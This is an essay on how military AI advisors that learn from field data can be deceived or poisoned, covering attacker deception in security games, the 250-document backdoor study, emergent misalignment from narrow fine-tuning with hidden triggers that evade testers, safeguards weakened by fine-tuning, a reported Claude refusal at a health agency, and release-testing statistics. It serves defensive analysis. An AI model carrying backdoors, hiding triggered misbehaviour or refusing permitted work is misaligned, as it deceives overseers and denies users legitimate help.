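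In their example, one guard protects targets A and B, and an attack succeeds only if the guard is elsewhere. The defender loses 1 in any successful attack, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. A defender who knew this would guard A three-quarters of the time, because the attacker could then expect only 0.75 from either target (3 × 1/4 or 1 × 3/4). If the defender instead has to learn the attacker's preferences from its responses, the attacker can act as if A were also worth only 1, and the defender will learn to split the guard's time equally. The attacker then attacks A, succeeds half the time and averages 1.5, which doubles both its gain and the defender's loss.

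The defender cannot detect the lie, because an attacker that keeps acting this way looks exactly like one that really values the targets equally. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always get its best possible result by leading the defender to the plan that is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that plan without any data, so the learning has achieved nothing. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this work to a wider class of games and shows that the deceiver can always compute a nearly optimal lie in several of them.

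The defender can partly remedy this by committing to guard B slightly less than the learned plan recommends, 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. An attacker with equal preferences would then choose B, so the impostor must either attack B and earn about 0.5, less than it would have earned by acting honestly, or reveal its deception. More elaborate rules of this kind significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games. However, they depend on the attacker continuing to act on the preferences it is faking. An enemy planning a single decisive attack could do so until that day, a possibility the analysis deliberately excludes.

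### Experiments on neural networks

Much of the experimental work concerns image classifiers. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that update themselves on the unlabeled pictures they receive. The pictures were small photographs, degraded to imitate a change in conditions. An attacker mixed in subtly altered pictures, and the researchers measured the classifiers' errors on other users' pictures.

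| Method | Error with no attack (%) | Error under the most damaging attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 43.8 | Not applicable |
| TENT, a simple updating method | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| EATA, which filters out uncertain pictures | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights slowly | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| ROID, which also averages slowly | 16.4 | 19.1 |

Updating more than halved the error when nobody interfered. Under attack, TENT did far worse than a model that had never updated, but the attack barely affected CoTTA and ROID. Both average the network's weights slowly, which resembles applying a forgetting factor close to 1 to a hit rate. These results suggest that a well-chosen updating method can beat a frozen model even under attack. However, the attack consisted of small changes to digital pictures, and a method that resists these might still learn from a field full of convincing dummy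 tanks.

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers a much more limited attacker, who can poison the data for only one task in a sequence and never sees the model. The paper notes that most standard defences look for a small share of bad data among mostly good data. They are poorly suited to this kind of learning, because a network that trains on one batch at a time may receive a batch that is mostly poisoned.

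Poisoning has been studied less in military images. *AutoDetect* (2025) investigates poisoning of models that find military vehicles in images. Suitable military datasets were scarce, so the researchers had to collect and label their own images. Their first impression was that a known type of attack was feasible in this setting, and they found most published methods of detecting poisoned data unsuitable for their military use.

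#### The 250 documents

The best-known recent experiment concerns language models. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study of its kind, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The study examined how many bad documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

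The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

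The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what an armed force would do with field data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An army therefore can't assume that a large archive will make a few bad records harmless.

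Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. The study did not involve military advice, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could make a model favour a bad plan in a particular situation, which is much subtler than producing gibberish. The attacker also wrote the training documents directly, so the study doesn't show how many staged events would have a similar effect. The share of decoys, as well as their number, affects the air base's hit probability.

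### Defences

Defences that work well against forged reports may do nothing against staged events.

| Defence | Against forged reports | Against decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating sources | Keeps outsiders' reports out | Fails |
| Limiting each source's weight | Works if few sources are false | Works if decoys reach few bases |
| Robust averages | Work if most sources are honest | Work if decoys reach fewer than half the bases |
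| Caps on daily change | Buy time | Buy time |
| Separate estimates for each target type | Help little | Work if sensors can tell decoys apart |
| Trusted test data | Reveal the error | Reveal the error if the data are recent and the targets confirmed |

Authentication means each radar or unit digitally signs its reports, so the advisor can check where a report came from and that nobody has altered it. Without it, an intruder in the network could enter 22 false hits in a few seconds and avoid paying for decoys. Authentication is well worth having, but it would not stop the decoy attack, because the base's own radar would sign every decoy hit with a valid signature.

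Limiting how much any one source can influence the model only works if there are several sources. Suppose ten bases pool their results, each with a tenth of the weight, and the enemy sends decoys to one of them until its recorded hit rate is 1.0. The pooled estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.46, and the advisor recommends four interceptors instead of five, which is a much smaller mistake than it would make if it learned from that base alone.

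A median works better than a mean. If five bases report hit rates of 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 1.00, the mean is 0.52 and the median is 0.41, which gives the right recommendation. The advisor has to take the median of the bases' rates, because the median of individual results would nearly always be a hit or a miss. The enemy can defeat this method by sending decoys to three of the five bases. Even without decoys, using the median will discard the unusual rate reported by the first base to meet a new drone, when that base's reports matter most.

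A cap on daily change gives people time to notice a problem. If the estimated hit rate can move by at most 0.02 a day, decoys need 15 days to raise it from 0.4 to above 0.68. But when a new drone really cuts the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.4, the estimate takes 18 days to fall to 0.44, and the advisor recommends too few interceptors meanwhile. The base could cap only rises in the estimate, because wasting interceptors is usually better than letting drones through. An enemy might then send unusually hard-to-hit targets to make the base use up its stock, so whether to cap falls too depends partly on how many interceptors are left.

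A more direct defence is to keep a separate hit rate for each type of target. If the advisor keeps one rate for slow targets and another for fast ones, 110 slow decoys change only the rate for slow targets. A decoy must differ from the real drone in some way, or it would be just as hard to hit. The defence works if the sensors record that difference. Speed and height are easy to record, but if the real drones are hard to hit because they carry a jammer that the radar can't detect, the decoys will end up in the same category as the real drones. Finer categories also leave less data in each. A base with 60 engagements a month and six types of target averages ten engagements per type.

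Trusted test data are results that people have checked and that the model never trains on. Suppose inspectors examine wreckage and flight records and confirm 20 shots at real drones, of which 8 hit. If p were 0.8, the chance of so few hits would be about 1 in 10,000, so these 20 shots are enough to expose the misled estimate. The test data have to be recent, because a correct update would fail a test based on results from before a real change. They also have to include misses, which are harder to confirm because they leave no wreckage under the base's guns. Together with separate estimates, trusted test data are probably the best defence against decoys, because they check the model against shots at real drones.

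For classifiers, developers can also filter out suspicious training examples. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compared several filters in theory and experiment. Limiting the size of the inputs was always weak. The best filter used clean starting data to estimate where each class normally lies, then rejected examples too far from their class along the line between the two class averages. Error was usually lowest when the filter let through 70 or 90 per cent of the honest examples, because stricter filters blocked too much of what the model needed to learn.

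They also analysed a defence in which the attacker can submit examples but someone else labels them correctly. This is the nearest formal equivalent to staging. They proved that correct labels stop the attacker completely in some cases, but in others the attacker can still move the model quickly to a chosen target. They did not test this part experimentally.

How much damage an attacker can do also depends heavily on how hard the task is to learn. In one of their mathematical examples, where each clean example contains everything the model needs, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can't cause errors on more than 10 per cent of the clean ones. In another, where there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one of them, the same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. Estimating a hit probability is closer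 to the first example, because every clean record of a shot bears on it directly. Modelling how an enemy brigade behaves is much closer to the second.

### Is a frozen model a safer target?

A frozen model can't learn anything false in the field, though an enemy may have poisoned its original training data. An enemy can also study it at leisure, because it doesn't change. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), which concerns military systems, warns that an enemy could capture a deployed model and learn its design and weights, or query it until it leaks sensitive training data. With a captured copy, the enemy could search for mistakes that the model would make at every headquarters running the same version.

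An updating model is harder for an enemy to study, but this gives only limited protection. Su and colleagues note that many attacks rely on questioning a fixed model repeatedly, which fails if the model changes with every question. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning and predicts that attackers will turn to gradual poisoning over many learning cycles. However, the attackers in Su and colleagues' tests built a working copy of the model using only its original weights and its answers to their own pictures. Their attacks did about as much damage as attacks with full access. An enemy wouldn't normally see a military advisor's answers, but it could get clues to them by counting the interceptors that the base fires.

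The air base example allows a rough comparison between a frozen advisor and one that updates. If the advisor is frozen at p = 0.8 and the enemy's new drones have a true p of 0.4, then 36 per cent of them get through the recommended two interceptors every night, without any deception by the enemy. To get the same result against an advisor that updates, the enemy must keep decoys at 47 per cent of engagements, or about nine decoys for every ten real drones. The updating advisor is therefore clearly harder to beat in a long campaign, but for a single large raid, sending 13 decoys in advance may be worthwhile for the enemy.

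A base could instead freeze its advisor on a cautious assumption, so that it always recommends five interceptors per drone. No number of decoys could then lower the recommendation to two, but the base would use 60 interceptors against 12 drones, when 24 would be enough if p were really 0.8. A base with plenty of interceptors might accept the extra use, but one that is running short has to learn from its results and needs to check what it has been shooting at.

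## What changes when the advisor is a language model?

A language model learns to write by training on an enormous body of text, and most of that training happens long before any army buys the model. An advisor built on one can answer a staff officer's questions on almost any subject, from bridge loads to enemy radio habits. Its advice can change when someone adds a record that the model reads, when engineers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data), or when the company that made the model replaces it.

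| Change | Effect on the weights | Who usually makes it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records | None | Soldiers and staff | Delete the record and any copies |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of them move | The army or a contractor | Go back to the earlier version |
| Replacement | All are new | The company | Go back to the old model, if the army still has it |

### Records the model reads

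The US Army's Victor depends mainly on added records. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described a prototype to WIRED in spring 2026. According to the account of that interview in IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*, Victor combines a Reddit-style forum for soldiers with a chatbot, VictorBot, which draws its answers from the posts and cites them. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing the system in August, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026). AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reported that in the same month the Army also began loading data from more than 1,600 databases, including after-action reviews and doctrine, and planned to begin releasing the tool in October.

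VictorBot probably looks up the war records when it answers a question, though news reports loosely describe it as trained on them. IBTimes UK writes that the Army is training the chatbot on classified data from combat in Ukraine and Iran, and Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) also describes the model as trained on information from the two wars. But the system Miller described to WIRED uses retrieval, since a chatbot can cite a particular post reliably only if software supplies that post along with the question. The U.S. Army likewise describes Victor as connecting existing repositories so that users get one combined answer, and doesn't mention training a model on their contents. IBTimes UK also reports that a vendor will run and fine-tune the models, so some of the same records could still end up in the weights.

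In a typical retrieval system, software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a soldier asks how to set up a jammer for a mission, the software converts the question the same way, finds the few passages whose lists are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses these passages to write its answer, and its weights don't change.

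Suppose a sergeant posts that a new enemy drone loses its video link when jammed on a certain frequency. By the next morning, the chatbot can pass this on to every unit. If the post is wrong, a moderator can read it, see who wrote it and when, and delete it. If engineers had instead trained the model on the post, the claim would be harder to remove, because training would have spread it over weights that also hold a lot of other information. The surest way to remove it would be to go back to an earlier version of the model and train again without the post.

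Nobody will read 1,600 databases in advance. The store lets people trace a bad answer to its source once somebody complains, but even then the cited post may not support what the model wrote.

False information from a note can also stay on the forum after a moderator deletes the note. If 30 soldiers ask the chatbot about the drone before the deletion, and three of them repost the answer in their own words, those three posts remain. Because they agree, the next reader or the model could treat them as independent confirmation. The forum software could prevent some of this by marking posts that draw on a chatbot's answer and linking them to the original note.

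A false note also doesn't lose influence with age unless designers add a rule for that. In the air base's formula, with a forgetting factor of 0.95, a false report has about 36 per cent of its original weight after 20 more engagements and 5 per cent after 60. Retrieval software picks passages by how well they match the question, and a two-year-old note about a rare radar may be the best match because nobody has written another. An expiry date would help with notes about enemy equipment, but it would make less sense for notes about the load a bridge can carry.

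Agents that write their own notes can also get stuck by relying on a false note. Say an agent requests fuel from a depot, gets no reply because of a network fault, and saves a note that the depot is closed. It then sends its requests elsewhere and never collects the evidence that would correct the note. This is the same problem as the surveillance drone's abandoned sector, except that the cause is a single saved sentence rather than missing data.

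The Army also wants Victor to compare doctrine with soldiers' reports and flag where a large part of the force isn't following doctrine. AFCEA quotes Paul Reese of the Army's Combined Arms Center as saying that people would then decide what to change. Such a comparison could have been very useful to Coastal Command in 1941. But a widespread habit may be a good adaptation or a shortcut that hasn't yet gone wrong, and to find out which, people would have to look at outcomes rather than count the soldiers who share it.

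### Weighing the evidence

Once the records are in the prompt, the model still has to weigh them against earlier evidence. If it is given the 20 engagements with 9 hits and told that the developers estimated a hit rate of 0.8 from ten comparable shots, the right answer is 0.57. A model that replies 0.45 has used only the field records, while a reply of 0.8 just repeats the developers' estimate.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed language models series of flips from biased coins and measured what probability the models gave to the next result. The models often started from a badly biased estimate, and the flips influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. Given enough flips, they updated their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting estimate rather than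 the updating.

That is fairly good news for an advisor with plenty of reports but bad news for one with few, because the prior matters most when evidence is scarce. It also means that writing "assume a hit rate of 0.8" into the instructions may have less effect than an engineer expects. A tester can read the strength of the prior directly from the beta formula, but would have to estimate a language model's by feeding in runs of misses and seeing how many it takes to change the answer.

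In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had language models recommend flights to a simulated traveller with hidden preferences about factors such as price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller wanted. A program applying Bayes' rule improved from round to round, but most of the language models improved little after the first round and finished well behind it.

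The coin models only had to continue a pattern, whereas the flight models had to infer what someone wanted from that person's choices. An advisor that infers an enemy commander's priorities from his attacks has the same kind of task as the flight models, with the added difficulty that the commander may be trying to deceive it.

Qiu and colleagues improved the models by fine-tuning them to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its early wrong ones. This worked better than training them on the traveller's actual choices, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model an army could buy now would perform, but a tester can easily repeat either experiment on any new model. Where a formula exists, the language model doesn't need to do the calculation. Ordinary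 software can revise the hit probability, and the language model can explain to the duty officer why the base now needs three interceptors per drone.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

The US Army expects to fine-tune models and wants both model developers and soldiers to have the means to do so in its next-generation command system, according to the Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

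The radar and robot experiments measured what networks forget when they train on new data. With language models, training on one narrow subject can also change behaviour on subjects that never appeared in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, some in favour of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

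Two variations are relevant to military data. In one, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broad change didn't appear, although the code was just as insecure. So the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter as well as their content. In the other, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The resulting model behaved badly on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

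Later work showed that the effect does not depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse most of the misalignment. In their tests with mixed data, broad misalignment appeared only when about a quarter or more of the examples were wrong.

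An army's accurate damage assessments describe violence, but they don't show an assistant harming the person who asked for help. The security-class result suggests that such records are fairly safe in this respect, though it comes from code and is therefore limited evidence about military records.

Records of advice are more worrying. Suppose an army fine-tunes its model on 10,000 past staff recommendations, and 3,000 of them were poor because officers were rushed or wanted to please a commander. Though nobody meant any harm, these examples would resemble the bad medical advice, since both are confident answers that would hurt whoever followed them. At 30 per cent of the data, they would also exceed the share at which Wang and colleagues began to see trouble. The model might learn only to write poor recommendations. The experiments can't settle whether it would learn anything worse, because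 their bad examples were wrong on purpose, whereas mistakes in real staff work are mostly accidental. If the army knew the outcomes of past recommendations, it could remove those that led to bad ones.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, though the effect is milder. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and found both models more likely to comply with harmful requests afterwards. The models are old, but the result bears more directly on military use than the insecure-code result does, since most operational data are harmless records such as fuel returns. If an advisor's legal limits come only from its training, a month of fine-tuning on such records could weaken them. That is a good reason to enforce limits in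 software outside the model, and to test a fine-tuned model on subjects far from its new data.

### A new model from the company

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, set a goal of fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models. If a company released a new model every three months, for example, a headquarters could get a new advisor four times a year.

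A deployed language model should stay the same until it is replaced. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in a dispute with the Pentagon that began over contract terms. The company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified environments, the company has no access to it and no technical means to disable or alter it. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests and approves every model first.

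Anthropic gave further evidence in a parallel case in California. It said that deployed Claude models are static and don't degrade or change on their own. It also said that it can't patch a model like ordinary software, and has to train a new one that completely replaces it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats this evidence as unrebutted.

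In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of operations. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as the company introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors. In May the Pentagon was still arguing that the company might shut the model off at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In June it issued a new decision saying that the supply chain risk designation had never depended on Anthropic having access to the deployed model. Anthropic replied that the record clearly showed it had, MLex (2026) reported.

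The two courts applied different statutes and reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also noted that nowhere in the record did the government explain why the Pentagon's tests before deployment would fail to catch drift or hidden biases. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this statute without hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never changes the model again. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

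Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California order describes an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than the version for national-security users, and says the company worked promptly to resolve it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the military version would behave, but it does show that a model's training can determine whether an advisor answers at all.

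On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The California court's injunction against the first designation remains in force.

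The argument over remote control has narrowed a good deal, whoever wins. A company influences a model by training it, and that influence reaches the army when the army accepts the model. The appeals court observed that Anthropic could in theory push updates, but according to the evidence in California, any update would be a new model that the Pentagon would have to approve first. The tests before approval are therefore the army's main protection against a bad replacement, and a 30-day target leaves less time for them. "Static" describes only the model's weights. If staff add records to the store that the model reads, its advice can change the same day without the company's involvement.

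### Why a replacement needs new tests

Replacing the language model can change the advice more than months of updates from field data, even if the new model's maker never saw a field report. Suppose testers put 200 staff questions to both models, and the old one answers 180 correctly while the new one answers 186. The new model may have corrected 14 old mistakes and made 8 new ones. Officers who had learned which questions the old model handled badly would check the new model's answers to those, but they would have no reason to check the 8 that the old model had always answered correctly.

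*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the person and model perform worse together if the new model makes mistakes where the person doesn't expect them. A comparison of two models should therefore count the answers that went from right to wrong, as well as each model's total number of correct answers.

Sometimes the new version is worse at a task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which had the same product name. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, and few military staffs need to identify prime numbers, but a user who relied on the name alone would have had no warning of the decline.

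When the army replaces the language model, it also needs to retest the parts around it. Engineers will have adjusted the written instructions and the number of retrieved passages to suit the old model, and the new one may respond differently to both. Any fine-tuning changed only the old model's weights, so the army has to repeat it on the new model and check again for side effects. The army should also test refusals separately, because the new model may decline requests that the old one answered.

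The military also sometimes replaces a model for reasons other than the availability of a better one. After the designation in March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. A staff that had used Claude would have to switch to another company's model, with different training and mistakes, and its test results and experience with Claude would be of little use in predicting how the new model would behave.

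## What must be shown before an updated model is used?

A new version of an advisor may come from a software company or from a technician at the air base. Either way, somebody has to decide on limited evidence whether it should replace the old one. A good release process gathers that evidence in stages, each of which can catch faults that the earlier ones missed. It should also release the new version to one base for a few days before the others, so that a fault the tests missed doesn't affect every base at once.

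### One update from start to finish

Suppose the air base's recognition network labels each approaching object as a propeller drone, a jet drone, a bird or a friendly aircraft (the numbers are again invented). The jet drones are new, and the current version often labels them as friendly aircraft, so the advisor leaves them out of its forecast. After six weeks the base has 2,400 new radar and camera recordings, and its engineers want to release a retrained network.

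The team updating the model first checks the data. They remove duplicates, confirm that each recording carries a valid signature from a known sensor, and set aside labels that nobody has verified. They also compare the mix of targets with earlier months, because a sudden run of slow, easy ones may be decoys. Then they split the recordings into training and test sets, keeping all recordings from the same raid in one set. A random split could put one picture of a drone in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set, and the network would score well by recognising something it had already seen.

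The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, requires an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include both typical and unfamiliar conditions.

The engineers train the network on old and new recordings together so that it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a different model on each run. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. If the engineers train five versions and release the one with the best test score, that score will partly reflect luck. They should choose among the five using separate data and save the independent test for the one they pick. They may also have to compress the network to fit the base's computer. Because compression can change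 the network's answers, they should test the compressed version.

If the engineers use an AI coding tool to write the training software, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 also applies. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. But the instruction covers code, and retraining can change how a network behaves without changing its code.

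The engineers then run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles the cases the old one handled well. They keep a list of safety-critical cases, such as a medical helicopter flying low at night, or a fighter returning with a broken transponder (the device that identifies it to friendly radar). Any failure on this list stops the release. On ordinary cases, they count how many wrong answers the update corrected and how many new errors it introduced.

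Testers also have to evaluate the advisor as a whole, not only the network's accuracy, because a more accurate network can lead to worse advice. The old network put many jet drones under the wrong label, so the advisor has few records labeled as shots at jets. Once the new network labels jets correctly, the recommended number of interceptors for a jet will depend almost entirely on the prior, which may come from tests on slower targets.

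The new version then goes through shadow running. For two weeks, officers keep using the old version while the new one processes the same live data and the software records its answers without showing them to anyone. Out of 3,000 objects, the two versions disagree about 30. Analysts can learn which version is better by investigating only those 30, though they should also check a sample of the rest in case both versions make the same mistake. Suppose exactly one version is right in each disagreement, and the base requires the new version to be right in at least 20 of the 30. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the new version would pass by luck about 4.9 per cent of the time.

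Shadow running can't show what happens when people follow the new version's advice, because nobody acts on it. If the new version recommends three interceptors and the base fires two, nobody learns whether the third would have hit. Shadow running also can't show whether officers will understand the new advice or trust it too much.

A limited release can show some of this. One base out of ten uses the new version for a week, preferably a base that jet drones attack. With 40 friendly flights a day, the network classifies 280 that week. If it mislabels 1 per cent of friendly aircraft as drones, it has a 94 per cent chance of doing so at least once before the other nine bases receive the new version. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because the same few aircraft fly the same routes every day.

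Before the release, the team writes down what will trigger a rollback, who will carry it out and how quickly. The trigger might be a single friendly aircraft labelled as a drone, or a CUSUM alarm on the rate of confirmed errors. The team should set it in advance because people who have worked on an update for weeks can usually find a reason to dismiss the first failure. The trigger should also depend on outcomes that people have checked, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

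Rolling back removes the new fault but restores the old one, because the old version still can't recognise jet drones. The base therefore needs a third option for when both versions are unsafe, such as having officers identify every fast object themselves. The Department of Defense allows for this in its manual by asking test organisations to support a return to "prior versions or safer modes".

The whole cycle takes about a month, and jet drones keep getting through in the meantime. The base can run the new network on recorded raids overnight instead of waiting two weeks for live ones. The recordings are nearly as good as live data for comparing two networks, though they won't reveal a fault in the connection to a live sensor.

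The recommended number of interceptors depends on the hit probability p through a simple formula, so testers can work out the recommendation for every possible value of p before delivery. A change in p then doesn't require another month of testing. Testers can also run the updating formula on long sequences of hits, misses and late reports to see how it behaves. After that, they mostly have to monitor the data going into the updating formula. They can't check every possible set of weights in a neural network, so each new version needs its own tests.

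### The statistics of frequent updates

Testing each version properly takes many cases. Suppose testers show the new network 300 independent cases of friendly aircraft and it labels every one correctly. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. So the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, a shortcut called the rule of three.

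| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Mistakes at that rate, with 40 friendly flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 a day |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1 every 2.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 1 every 25 days |

A network that passed 300 tests could therefore misclassify a friendly aircraft as a drone two or three times a week. An officer might catch each mistake, but few commanders would be happy with that error rate as the proven standard.

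Strict tests also reject good versions. If a single mistake in 300 cases blocks release, a network with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of being rejected.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 pictures come from only ten flights, with 30 nearly identical pictures from each, they provide little more evidence than ten tests. Ten tests without a failure rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent. A test report that gives the number of pictures without the number of flights can be very misleading.

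Suppose the base wants a new version every week. Testing each version on 300 fresh cases would take 15,600 cases a year, but the base has only 40 friendly flights a day, or 14,600 a year. Testers would have to reuse old cases or simulate new ones. Reuse is reasonable as long as the developers learn only whether a version passed. Once they see which cases it failed and train the next version on those, a pass no longer shows how the network will handle cases it hasn't seen.

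Frequent updates also make it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Under the shadow-running rule, a version no better than the old one has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If engineers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Submitting 20 versions takes nearly two years with monthly updates, but less than three weeks with nightly ones.

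The base could require the new version to be right in 23 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20. A useless version would then pass about 0.26 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 useless versions passes would fall to 5 per cent. But a better version that is right in 70 per cent of disagreements would pass only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under the looser rule. To pass good versions more often under the stricter rule, the base would have to collect more disagreements, which means a longer shadow run.

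Slightly harmful updates can pass a test, and their effects add up. Small differences are hard to measure, so a team might accept any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor. After ten updates, accuracy could have fallen from 95 to 85 per cent even though every version passed. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep, and it is one way a model can drift even when the testing looks careful. The remedy is to compare each new version with the originally approved one as well as the latest. The comparison should use targets that haven't changed, because the original is already known to do badly on new ones such as jet drones.

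### What American rules require

The Pentagon's testing manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers AI-enabled systems in general, including decision-support models that aren't part of a weapon. The official in charge of a programme must write a plan for the period after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger renewed testing. Testers must establish when and how often models are trained, track changes through data and model versions, and make sure data drift can be detected promptly. They must also test whether the system can survive attacks such as data poisoning. The Pentagon also requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue through operations.

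These requirements match the release process fairly well, but the manual sets no thresholds. A programme could decide to retest after a five-point fall in accuracy or a twenty-point one. Leaving thresholds open makes sense for rules that cover everything from fuel forecasts to missile warning, but a programme can comply with the manual and still have a weak trigger for retesting.

The larger problem is that the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the results of its own actions. The department plans to add both when testing methods mature. Until then, the manual does not cover the newest advisors, such as the Army's Victor, or any advisor that learns by reinforcement which of its recommendations worked. Advisors that learn this way are especially vulnerable to feedback loops.

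Directive 3000.09, by contrast, treats quick updating as a safety requirement in itself. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, reprints the 2023 text with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. For weapons that need senior approval, tests before fielding must also have shown that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

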